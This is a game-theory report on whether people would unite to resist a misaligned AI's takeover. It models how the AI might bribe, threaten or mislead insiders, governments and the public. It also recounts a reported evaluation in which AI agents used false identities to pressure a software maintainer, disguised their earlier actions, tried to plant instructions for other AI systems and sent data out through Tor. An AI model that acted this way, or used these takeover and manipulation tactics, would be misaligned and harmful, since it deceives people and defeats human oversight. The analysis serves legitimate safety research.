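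Economists call the satisfaction of doing one's part a "warm glow". Hammond proposes it as one way to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem, and models it by having each cooperator give extra weight to his own cooperation. But in his formula the extra weight matters most when few others cooperate and has no effect when everyone does. That is closer to the pride row than to the loyalty row. People with such feelings might resist when nobody else will and relax once the others have joined in.

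Sen thought that players with assurance preferences would cooperate if they knew each other's preferences and knew each other to be rational. Macintosh objects that preferring joint cooperation is different from preferring to cooperate whatever the other does. If the two choose in secret, each wants to cooperate if the other will, but knowing this about each other gives neither a reason to cooperate. The objection is right, and it applies to two engineers who cannot consult each other. Even a correct finding that R exceeds T doesn't establish that they will resist.

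Macintosh also argues that a person cannot consistently rank outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma and actions as in an assurance game, because she would then prefer both T to R and R to T. Anyone diagnosing the engineers' game should therefore include conscience in the payoffs before naming the game. Otherwise they may call it a prisoner's dilemma because of the money, then treat loyalty as a separate force that somehow solves it.

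*Mutual support in games* notes that laboratory experiments provide plenty of evidence that people care about others' payoffs as well as their own. But a model that lets preferences include anything is easy to abuse. If an engineer resists, an analyst can always say that she was loyal, and if she sells out, that she wasn't loyal enough. Her preferences explain her choice only if there is some evidence of them besides the choice.

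### People who expect or welcome an AI victory

Some people see little reason to resist because they expect to live well under AI. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that if an AI can make believable promises to people who help it seize power, it should also be able to make believable bargains under ordinary law. It could sell its labour, acquire property and rise into management. Humans would retire very rich and gradually lose influence.

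In this future the AI pays everyone, including people who objected, so b, the special reward for helping, is zero. V also shrinks, because it is the difference between a human victory and life under AI. If one resister has a 20% chance of winning, two have an 80% chance, and c is still 10, the game is a stag hunt when V is between about 17 and 50. Between 12.5 and 17 it is a prisoner's dilemma, and below 12.5 it is deadlock. Someone convinced by Barnett would say there is nothing to resist.

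The main difficulty with his view is telling an AI that means to coexist from one that means to take over later. Early on, both would make generous offers and keep them, because human institutions could still punish them for cheating. Good behaviour under that threat is weak evidence of what either would do once the threat had gone. Unfortunately, resistance would also be easiest in this early period.

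Others would welcome the succession even if they gained nothing from it. Park and Tegmark quote Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, as saying that humans should "embrace it and prepare for it". They also quote a passage in which Elon Musk warned that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct, and the Google co-founder Larry Page replied that this would simply be the next stage of evolution.

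In October 2026, Musk was at the centre of a quarrel over such views. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, recounts a post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, understood him to want machines to replace humans. Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post similarly and asked others whether they agreed with Musk. A month earlier, Hendrycks (2026) had warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

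A person who wants AI to succeed humanity has a negative V and is in deadlock when she approves of the AI in question, but she may not approve of every AI. Sutton speaks of "greater beings", and an AI that bribes technicians and punishes their colleagues might not strike him as one. Torres also discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But he wants scientists to have time to solve the alignment problem first. Someone with his views could hope for rule by a trustworthy AI and still cut the power to a misaligned one.

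Torres claims, without citing a poll, that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence to take over. Even if this is roughly right, the few exceptions could matter a great deal. If one engineer has stag hunt preferences and the other has deadlock preferences, the second takes the reward whatever the first does, so the first does better to take it too. Hendrycks worries about people inside AI companies, some of whom would be among the first to receive an offer.

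### What a survey would have to ask

Surveys about AI risk mostly don't measure whether people prefer joint resistance. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher now.

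He uses the survey to show that AI companies did not invent worry about AI. It supports that point well, but it is much less informative about R and T. Respondents were asked how likely a bad outcome is, but not what they would do to prevent it or accept in exchange for allowing it. The question also combines two outcomes that would affect the value of a bribe in opposite ways. If the AI kills everyone, its reward is nearly worthless, but if it only takes power away from humans, a comfortable place in its service might be the best option available.

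Three questions would be enough to identify a respondent's game. Researchers would describe the AI's offer and the chances of success, then ask what she would do if she knew that the other engineer would resist, and what she would do if she knew that he would accept the offer. If she would resist in the first case and accept in the second, she is in a stag hunt. The reverse is chicken, and if she would resist in both cases, there is no dilemma. If she would accept in both, researchers would also ask whether she would rather that both resisted or that both accepted. She is in a prisoner's dilemma if she prefers that both resist, and in deadlock if she prefers that both accept. Repeating the questions with larger rewards and worse odds would show where her answers change.

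Such answers would still be weak evidence about behaviour. A respondent gives up nothing by telling a pollster that she would resist, and one who intends to accept the AI's offer has good reason to say so too, especially if T exceeds P and she benefits from others' resistance. Respondents also picture different AIs: some will imagine Barnett's well-behaved trader and others Yudkowsky and Soares's killer. A poll of the general public is also little evidence of what the technicians and officials whom the AI needs would do, since they would receive larger offers and face more immediate danger.

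### How wrong beliefs keep people from uniting

People can also prefer the wrong thing because they misjudge their situation. In Park and Tegmark's model, members of a movement vote on whether to unite. The model shows how much such errors can matter because it derives the chances of victory from the strength and unity of each side.

A movement in m parts faces an opponent in n parts with s times its total strength. The two fight one battle at a time along a line. The movement wins the conflict once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and it loses once it has lost m more than it has won. Each part of the movement has a share 1/m of its strength, and each part of the opponent a share 1/n of the opponent's. The movement's chance of winning a battle is therefore 1/(1 + x), where x = sm/n is the strength of one of the opponent's parts relative to one of the movement's. Its chance of winning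 the whole conflict is

$$q(m)=\frac{1-x^{m}}{1-x^{m+n}},$$

or m/(m + n) in the special case where x = 1.

With s = 10 and n = 10, a movement split in two wins a third of its battles. To prevail, it has to get ten victories ahead before it falls two behind, which has a probability of 3/4095, or about 0.07%. A united movement wins half its battles and has to get ten ahead before it falls one behind, which has a probability of 1/11, or about 9.1%. Uniting makes victory about 124 times as likely, but a united movement still usually loses.

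Park and Tegmark prove that unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent, but it isn't always best in this model. If the two sides are equally strong and the opponent is split into ten parts, the movement has a 97% chance of winning in four parts and a 90% chance in one, because a divided movement can survive a few defeats. The numbers can also change if luck matters more or less in each battle, or if attackers or defenders have an advantage.

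In the voting condition given earlier, b is the benefit of victory in each later period, not a bribe. Rearranging the condition shows that a member supports unity if b/c is greater than (eʳ − 1) divided by the gain in the chance of victory. At r = 5% and s = 10, this gives the threshold of 0.57. Park and Tegmark name five obstacles to uniting, and the table shows the effect of one of them with everything else unchanged. The values of r and s are illustrative.

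| Obstacle | What the member is like | When she supports unity |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | She discounts the future heavily, here at r = 50% | b more than 7.2 times c |
| Naivety | She underestimates the harm of defeat, so she thinks b is smaller than it is | b more than 0.57 times c, but she may wrongly think it is less |
| Collaborationism | She expects to gain from the opponent's victory, so b is negative | Never, even if c is zero |
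| Defeatism | She thinks the opponent is stronger than it is, here s = 20 | b more than 105 times c |
| Complacency | She thinks the opponent is weaker than it is, here s = 1 | Never, because she thinks a united movement would do worse |

Of the errors that are a matter of degree, defeatism has by far the largest effect. Doubling a member's estimate of the opponent's strength multiplies the benefit she requires by about 185. A misaligned AI that wanted to divide its opponents might therefore spend less by exaggerating its power than by paying them.

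Park and Tegmark describe collaborationists as people who expect a personal benefit, and they list Sutton's remarks as an example of words that could encourage this attitude. But Sutton's argument isn't about his own benefit. Although b is negative for both Sutton and someone who wants the money, an argument that might change the second person's mind, such as evidence that the AI breaks its promises, wouldn't change Sutton's.

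Their evidence for the five obstacles is suggestive. They describe digital artists who dismissed AI image generators as overhyped in 2022, waited to see what would happen, and lost ground when the technology improved within a year. They also describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering group that the packaging industry created. Its campaigns split environmentalists between those who wanted to pick up litter and those who wanted less packaging. They quote AI executives whose remarks could encourage each weakness, but they admit that the quotations do not prove that the executives intended to divide anyone. The quotations also do not show that anyone who heard them became less willing to unite.

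None of the five obstacles is free riding, because the unanimity rule prevents anyone from staying out, avoiding c and still getting the better odds. Suppose instead that the movement could unite without her, and that her joining would raise its chance of winning from 8.1% to 9.1%. At a discount rate of 5%, she would join only if b were more than about 5.1 times c, although she would vote for everyone, including herself, to join if b were more than about 0.57 times c.

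## Counting who chooses and how many are needed

Real data centres depend on more than two engineers. A night shift, a fuel supplier, a grid operator and several regulators might each be able to hurt the AI, and it might survive losing the cooperation of some of them but not all. When more than two people are choosing, the game depends on their number, n, and on the threshold k, the number who must resist for resistance to succeed.

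### One, all or some

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analyse a game of this kind. Each person either makes a fixed contribution to a public good or makes none, and the good appears only if enough people contribute. Here the contribution is resisting and the good is a human victory. With the earlier values (V = 100, c = 10 and b = 20), and if k resisters are sure to win and fewer are sure to lose, each person's payoffs are these:

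| Others who resist | She resists | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than k − 1 | −10 | 20 |
| Exactly k − 1 | 90 | 20 |
| k or more | 90 | 100 |

Resisting is better only in the middle row, where her choice decides the result. In the other rows, resisting doesn't change the result, and she loses 30 if too few others resist or 10 if enough do.

When k = 1, the top row disappears, because a lone resister always wins. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, a many-player version of chicken. If each person makes a definite choice, exactly one person resists in every equilibrium. Everyone has the same payoffs, so the payoffs don't determine who that person is.

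People who can't settle that may leave it to chance, each resisting with a probability that makes the others indifferent between their two choices. With these payoffs, a person is indifferent when the chance that none of the others resists is 10/80, or one in eight. In a group of two, each person resists with probability 7/8, and the chance that nobody resists is 1/64. In a group of ten, each resists with a probability of about 21%, and the chance that nobody resists is about 10%. That chance approaches 12.5% as the group grows, so larger groups are less likely to have anyone who resists. If the AI raises its reward from 20 to 60, the chance that none of the ten resists roughly doubles, to 21%.

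When k = n, everyone is needed and the bottom row disappears. The game becomes Sen's assurance problem, a stag hunt with many players. Nobody can free ride, but resistance fails if even one person is frightened or bribed into not joining.

For thresholds in between, the group has both problems. Suppose there are ten people and four must resist. If exactly four do, none of them wants to stop, because the AI would then win and she would get 20 instead of 90. None of the other six wants to join, because she would get 90 instead of 100. Nobody resisting is also an equilibrium. Any other number is unstable, because fewer than four resisters are wasting their effort, and with more than four, any one of them could stop without letting the AI win. The group must therefore reach the threshold and settle which of the 210 possible teams of four will resist. An organiser who persuades everyone that at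 least four others will certainly resist puts each of them in the bottom row, where defecting is better.

Palfrey and Rosenthal also consider a version in which contributors get their contribution back if too few people contribute. Every equilibrium in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium with the refund, and where people randomise, the refund allows an equilibrium with more contributors on average. Someone who cuts a power line gets no refund, but someone who signs an open letter does if the organiser publishes it only after a hundred people have signed and the AI can't read the list beforehand.

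Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, ask what happens when such a group grows while k stays the same. They assume that people are identical and cannot take on different roles, so in equilibrium each contributes with the same probability. Where there are several such equilibria, they study the one that is best for the group. Even in that equilibrium, success becomes less likely with every person added. In their example, six contributors are needed and contributing costs a fifth of what the good is worth. The chance of success is about 97% in a group of seven and 47% in a group of 22. In a group of 23, the only equilibrium of this kind is that nobody contributes. They take their results as support for Olson's claim that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

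Their model has no bribe, but a reward that the AI pays in advance and never takes back adds to the cost of contributing. When six contributors are needed, each at a cost of 10, and victory is worth 100, groups of any size have some chance of success. An advance payment of 20 raises the cost to 30, and then groups of more than eight have no chance. These results assume that people can't divide up the roles. If six people are named on a roster, each knows that she is indispensable, and the size of the rest of the group no longer matters.

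### Payoffs against the number who resist

Few real struggles go from certain defeat to certain victory at a single threshold. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out a more flexible method after a hockey player suffered a severe head injury in 1969. Players told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but they did it because the others did. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) plots the payoffs to two choices as separate lines against the number of other people who make the first choice. At any given number, the choice with the higher line is better.

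Let x be the share of other people who resist, and consider three acts of resistance in a large town.

If workers strike at the AI's data centres, it can act against a few strikers but not against most of the workforce. The payoff is −40 + 100x for resisting and 20 + 10x for defecting.

The AI also wants control of the water supply, which townspeople could protect by keeping hand pumps running against its orders. If nobody does, everyone suffers, including those who sided with the AI. The payoff is 10 + 50x for resisting and −40 + 120x for defecting.

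Finally, some people propose a boycott of the companies the AI owns. Each boycotter forgoes discounts and favours worth 30, and the boycott benefits everybody by weakening the AI. The payoff is −10 + 60x for resisting and 20 + 60x for defecting.

| Share of others resisting | Strike: resist | Strike: defect | Pumps: resist | Pumps: defect | Boycott: resist | Boycott: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
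| 0% | −40 | 20 | 10 | −40 | −10 | 20 |
| 25% | −15 | 22.5 | 22.5 | −10 | 5 | 35 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 75% | 35 | 27.5 | 47.5 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| 100% | 60 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 80 |

The strike's lines cross where 90x = 60, at a share of 67%. Above that share, striking is better and more people join, while below it, strikers do better to go back to work and the strike collapses. This is a stag hunt with a tipping point, and both a full strike and no strike are equilibria. Between 60% and 67%, strikers get more than the 20 they would get if nobody had struck, but each would gain by going back to work. Schelling remarks that situations with two equilibria can contain an element of the prisoner's dilemma in this way.

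At the pumps, the lines cross where 50 = 70x, which is a share of 71%. Below that share, pumping is the better choice, so more people join, and above it some stop. The share therefore settles near 71%, as in a many-person game of chicken. Each person then gets about 46, which is much better than in a failed strike but less than the 60 each would get if everyone pumped.

The boycott is a prisoner's dilemma. Its lines never meet, because defecting yields 30 more whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is therefore that nobody boycotts and each person gets 20, although a full boycott would give each of them 50. Once more than half the town boycotts, the boycotters do better than they would with no boycott, and the free riders do better still. Schelling treats the smallest share that can benefit as an important property of any many-person dilemma, because a voluntary agreement must be at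 least that large to leave its members better off than having no agreement.

Schelling assumes that people can see how many others have made each choice, which he calls an especially easy case. He notes that some choices, such as resigning in protest, are always visible, while others are easy to hide. Strikers can count each other at the gate, but people who secretly sabotage the AI can't, so they can't tell how close they are to the tipping point, even though it is the same for them. A saboteur also can't go back to work as though nothing had happened.

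### Why large groups tend towards the prisoner's dilemma

An individual's share in the result shrinks as the group grows, while the cost of resisting and the AI's reward may not. Suppose that a group has an 80% chance of winning if everyone resists and none if nobody does, and that each resister adds an equal part of the 80 points. Keep the values of 100, 10 and 20. In a group of n people, greed and fear are then

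$$\text{greed}=14-\frac{64}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{fear}=30-\frac{80}{n}.$$

Greed is what a person gains by defecting when everyone else resists, and fear is what she gains by defecting when nobody else resists. With two people, both are negative, so each resists whatever the other does. With three or four, fear is positive and greed is still negative, so they are in a stag hunt. With five or more, both are positive, and the same struggle with the same odds becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

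With thousands of people, one person's effect on the odds is almost zero. The value of victory then raises the payoffs to resisting and defecting by practically the same amount, as in the boycott. The sign of greed therefore depends on the cost of resisting plus any reward a defector still expects from an AI that will probably lose. With an 80% chance of victory, these add up to 10 + 4 = 14.

A large group can escape the prisoner's dilemma if resisting becomes safer or more rewarding as numbers grow. Suppose betraying people who resist is worth −8 to a member, as in the earlier example of loyalty. That alone is too little to outweigh the 14 she gains by defecting. But if the AI can punish only a few people, and being one of thousands cuts her expected cost from 10 to 2, defecting saves her only 2 + 4 = 6, which is less than the 8 she loses through betrayal. She would still defect if nobody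 else resisted, because resisting alone would mean giving up 30 and she would have nobody to betray. The group is therefore in a stag hunt. Safety in numbers would not have been enough without loyalty, because even if it cut her expected cost to zero, she would still gain 4 by defecting.

When safety depends on the absolute number of resisters, a larger population can help. Schelling shows that adding people can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria. In the strike example, suppose each additional striker raises each payoff by a fixed amount, so that resisting gives a payoff of −40 + m and defecting gives 20 + 0.1m when m others strike. If each worker has fewer than 60 colleagues, the game is a deadlock, because even a full strike leaves everyone worse off than no strike. With 61 to 66 colleagues it is a prisoner's dilemma, and with 67 or more it is a stag hunt.

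Whether k grows with the population depends on how resistance works. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse, which a fixed number of shipowners can afford however many others use its light, with limits on whaling, which achieve nothing if enough ships ignore them. Sabotage is like the lighthouse, because if ten people can disable the AI, they can do it in a town of any size. Refusing to work for the AI is like limiting whaling. If the AI needs only 50 helpers from a population of 10,000, at least 9,951 people must refuse to stop it. If it needs 9,000 helpers, 1,001 refusals are enough. So the more of its own upkeep an AI automates, the more people must refuse, even if it offers the same rewards.

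The number of players also depends on who makes the decisions. Schelling supposes that existing organisations such as unions choose for their members. In the boycott, a union that contains a share s of the town raises everyone's payoff by 60s when it takes part, and each of its members gives up 30. The union therefore gains by taking part only if it contains more than half the town, whatever anyone else does. If the townspeople at the pumps form two equal unions, each does better by ordering its members to pump, whether or not the other does. In the strike, two equal unions are still in a stag hunt, since a union that strikes alone gets 10 instead of 20. These calculations assume that the unions can make their members obey, though each member still has her own reason to disobey.

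### When people differ

Everyone in the strike example has the same payoffs, so they all need the same share of colleagues to be striking before they join. Some real workers have more savings, more anger or fewer children. If striking is worth 30 more to someone than to the others, she joins once a third of her colleagues have, and if it is worth 60 more, she strikes even if nobody else does.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model from such differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before she does. This report calls it a "personal threshold" to distinguish it from k, the number of people at which resistance succeeds. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with personal thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window,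 the person with a threshold of 1 joins her, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins her.

The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what their group did. Even if nobody resists an AI, most people may have been willing to join resistance that had already started.

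His result also holds for less artificial distributions. At each step, people join if their threshold is no higher than the share who have already joined. If F(r) is the proportion with thresholds at or below r, the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter tries bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25 and varies how widely people differ. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100, even though the average person is no more willing to join than before.

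Chance also affects how many people act. Suppose personal thresholds in a large city are spread evenly, as in the first crowd, and 100 random people gather. There is a 37% chance that nobody is willing to start, and a further 14% chance that one person starts and nobody is ready to go second. So at most one person acts in about half of such gatherings, while a great many act in some of the others.

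An AI that knew people's thresholds could exploit this with a small bribe. In Granovetter's first crowd, it would need to pay only the person with a threshold of 1, and only enough to make her wait for one more person to join. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give some reason to doubt that this would work. They point out that Granovetter's people always join exactly when their threshold is met. In the paper's simulations, people sometimes join early, hold back or drop out, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version. This small amount of randomness makes the result much less sensitive to one missing person, because someone else may join by accident and fill the gap.

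Randomness can also start a movement that would otherwise never begin. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group whose members all have a threshold of 1, meaning that each will act once one other person does. Without an instigator, nobody acts. If someone occasionally acts without waiting, the others follow. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this mechanism might explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. That is plausible, but their simulations don't test it.

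Cascades of this sort need people who become more willing to join as others do, and who can see others joining. They suit a strike better than the hand pumps, where someone who sees most of the town already pumping has a reason to stop. In Granovetter's riot, the police are less likely to catch any one person as the crowd grows, but an AI with cameras everywhere and enough machines to act on what they record might not have that limitation.

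### Three groups an AI would face

The same takeover could put different people in different games. The diagnoses in this table rest on assumptions that may fail, and some of those failures would change which game people are in.

| Who chooses | How many must resist | Main assumption | Likely game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders who can refuse or raise the alarm | Perhaps one | The AI can't simply try someone else, and others act on a warning | Chicken, or no dilemma if resisting is cheap |
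| Governments or laboratories | Nearly all | One that holds out can build or shelter a dangerous AI | Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma, which is in dispute |
| The general public | Many | One person barely affects the result | Prisoner's dilemma, unless numbers bring safety or reward |

#### Insiders

Insiders are people whose position gives them some control over the AI, such as staff who can revoke its access or reviewers who approve its code. An incident in July 2026 shows how much one insider can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

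The worst incident involved an open-source software project, which one of the agents tried to get to accept harmful code. It researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers or employees who decide which changes to accept. It then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

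One refusal was enough because the change could not go in without that approval. If a plan requires five officials to sign, any one of them can stop it, so k = 1. But if the AI needs only one of the five and can ask each in turn, all five must refuse, so k = 5. The agent considered adopting a new identity to continue, and it tried to plant instructions where other people's AI systems might carry them out. If an AI can keep looking for another way in, a game where one resister is enough becomes one where everyone must refuse.

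The maintainer's refusal is weak evidence about how people respond to temptation. The agent used deception and pressure but offered no reward, and turning down suspicious changes is part of a maintainer's ordinary work. In the model, b was zero and c was small, so refusing was the better choice whatever anyone else did. An engineer offered a fortune to approve the same change would be in a different position.

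The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, an error led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. It also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

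On 28 July, for example, security monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, the team had ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines involved. The agents' activity had begun on 25 July, so the alarm came late, but one alarm was enough because a team was ready to act on it. A warning to colleagues who had all accepted the AI's offer would have achieved nothing and exposed whoever gave it as an opponent.

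When one alarm is enough, insiders are in a game of chicken if raising it is dangerous, and each may assume that someone else already has. If raising it is safe and routine, there is no dilemma. If the colleagues who must act on the alarm are undecided, they face their own threshold for how many of them must act.

#### Governments and laboratories

Few governments and companies can build the most advanced AI, and most of them would probably have to act together to stop a misaligned system. If four countries shut down their data centres and a fifth hosts the system, it may survive. The threshold k is then close to n, and the game is a stag hunt if each country prefers joint action to the advantages of being the only host. If the system needs more computing power than any one country has, k is lower, and each government has some reason to leave the shutdown to others.

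Published arguments about governments and laboratories mostly concern a different decision, whether to race to build a superintelligent AI. A laboratory that races expects to control what it builds and may fear a takeover as much as anyone, while someone who sides with the AI already knows that it pursues its own goals and helps it for a reward. In the race, the temptation T is the value of getting a superintelligence first rather than the engineers' bribe. Evidence that nobody can control such a system would give a racer a reason to stop, but a collaborator would learn nothing new from it. The two decisions could still merge if a government accepted help from an escaped AI to defeat a rival.

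In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Like people who want the United States to race, they assume that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous, because rivals would have reason to attack a project before it was finished, developers would have reason to hurry past safety work, and whoever controlled the result could overthrow their own government. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint to building alone, and would race only if it expected the other to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites them, adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait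 more likely to end in war.

One of their examples shows how the choice depends on expectations. The United States thinks building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of catastrophic loss of control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. With the same values, it would hold back if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%.

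Others call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, who argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, cite a paper with that label in its title. A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence escapes control, W the value of getting one first and keeping control of it, L the loss from a rival's doing so, and D the loss from a disaster, which harms everyone. Mutual restraint is worth 0. If both sides race, each is equally likely to get there first. Then

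$$T=(1-p)W-pD \qquad S=-(1-p)L-pD \qquad P=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(W-L)-pD.$$

Greed is equal to T, since R = 0, and it is positive when p is less than W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the line is 1%. Fear is always positive in this model. For W = L = 100 and D = 900, the payoffs are:

| Chance of losing control | R | T | P | S | Game |
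|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | −45 | −140 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −100 | −180 | −260 | Stag hunt |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a state would build a superintelligence even when it was sure that its rival would not. This condition, greed, does not depend on L, the harm from losing the race. People often argue that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma because a rival's victory would be terrible, but that is a reason for great fear, which is also present in a stag hunt.

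Katzke and Futerman say that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political collapse is enough to make both states prefer restraint. That isn't quite right in this model, because a 5% chance of disaster leaves greed positive when D is nine times W. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that states put survival first, which makes D very large compared with W. A leader who wants supremacy, or who would personally hold the new power, has a larger W. The concentration of power that they count as a danger to the state could attract the leader who would hold it.

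Disagreement among laboratories about their risks can make matters worse. If each sincerely believes it has a 5% chance of losing control and its competitors a 20% chance, each sees a large gain in being the one to build. An outsider who put everyone's risk at 20% would see a stag hunt, but each laboratory would still behave as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing may also raise the risk of losing control, as Katzke and Futerman argue. If a lone builder has a 5% chance of losing control and hurried competitors have a 16% chance, P falls to −144, just below S. The race is then a game of chicken, in which each side would like to be the only builder but would rather let the other win than race. Anyone who applies one of the labels to the AI race needs to estimate at least p, W and D, and how much haste adds to p.

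Two payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table must have been swapped by mistake. The table gives 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both build, which suits a stag hunt. But it also gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the one that builds, which would make holding back better whatever the other state did. Their text requires 0 for holding back alone and 2 for building alone.

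They also discuss conditional commitments. In a stag hunt, one state can bring the other along by credibly committing to hold back if the other does, because the other already wanted mutual restraint. A laboratory could likewise promise to slow down if its competitors do. That promise would be weak evidence of which game the laboratory is in, for the same reason that an engineer's promise to resist is. The laboratory's behavior after its competitors have visibly slowed down would be better evidence. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake, and they put more weight on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

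#### The general public

Most people will never control a power line or a code review. They can refuse to use the AI's services, join a strike, vote, hide someone, or pass on information, but each person's effect is tiny. By default, that puts them in a prisoner's dilemma like the boycott.

The strength of that dilemma depends on c and b, and both may be small for ordinary people. An AI has little reason to pay much to someone it doesn't need. If boycotting means only a slightly worse phone contract, a mild sense of duty is enough to reverse the sign of greed, and many people will take part. If it means losing a job or medical treatment, duty has to be much stronger. Instead of rewarding a few people, the AI can also offer convenience to everyone, which costs it little per person and looks to most people like ordinary shopping.

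If the AI needs much of the population, for instance to run farms and hospitals, the threshold for a general refusal is lower and each group of workers has more influence. People who belong to a union, a church or a neighbourhood association also face a smaller game among people who know them and can notice if they stay away. Personal thresholds then matter a great deal, and so does who starts. Millions of people may be willing to join a movement of a hundred thousand when hardly anyone would join a movement of ten, and from outside that public looks the same as one that wouldn't resist at all.

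## Working out how much trust in others is needed

In a stag hunt, each engineer wants to resist if the other will and to defect if the other won't, so her choice turns on how likely she thinks it is that her colleague will resist. Call that probability q. Resisting gives her an expected payoff of qR + (1 − q)S, and defecting gives her qT + (1 − q)P. Resisting is better when q(R − T) is greater than (1 − q)(P − S), and the two choices are equally good when q equals

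$$q^*=\frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}.$$

A player's required confidence is the probability of her colleague resisting above which she does better to resist too. In the stag hunt row of the earlier table, where one resister has a 20% chance of stopping the AI and two have an 80% chance, P − S is 10 and R − T is 34, so her required confidence is 10/(10 + 34), or about 23%. She does better to resist even if she thinks her colleague is three times as likely to sell out as to resist, because joining a resister gains her 34 and resisting alone loses her only 10. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare generalize this idea as p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player does best to keep to it whenever she thinks the probability that the others will keep to it is at least p.

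Threats also raise the required confidence. If a victorious AI would inflict a loss of 20 on anyone who had resisted it, the figure doubles to 46%. The AI has to deliver a reward when the reward works, but it carries out a threat only when the threat has failed.

### What the AI's reward buys

Now keep everything else in that row fixed and let the reward b vary. P − S becomes b − 10 and R − T becomes 50 − 0.8b, so

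$$q^*=\frac{b-10}{40+0.2b}.$$

| Reward b | R | T | S | P | Required confidence | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 36 | 10 | 20 | 23% | Stag hunt |
| 30 | 70 | 44 | 10 | 30 | 43% | Stag hunt |
| 40 | 70 | 52 | 10 | 40 | 62.5% | Stag hunt |
| 50 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 80% | Stag hunt |
| 60 | 70 | 68 | 10 | 60 | 96% | Stag hunt |
| 65 | 70 | 72 | 10 | 65 | None is enough | Prisoner's dilemma |
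| 75 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 75 | None is enough | Deadlock |

The game stays a stag hunt until b reaches 62.5, but as b rises toward that point, the trust needed to resist goes from very little to near certainty. At b = 40, both engineers would still much rather resist together, for 70 each, than defect together, for 40 each, but an engineer who thinks her colleague is 60% likely to resist should defect.

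In a game like this one, where both players face the same payoffs, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call a choice risk-dominant if it is better for someone who thinks the other player equally likely to do either thing. Defecting becomes risk-dominant when the required confidence passes 50%, which happens here at b = 33.3. It becomes dominant, meaning better even against a loyal partner, at b = 62.5. The AI can therefore make defection risk-dominant by offering about half as much as it would need to make it dominant.

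The fraction doesn't depend much on the numbers. In the original data centre, where cutting one line achieves nothing and cutting both is sure to work, the two prices are 40 and 90. These prices measure value to the engineer, not money. If a second million means less to her than the first, the AI saves more than half in cash.

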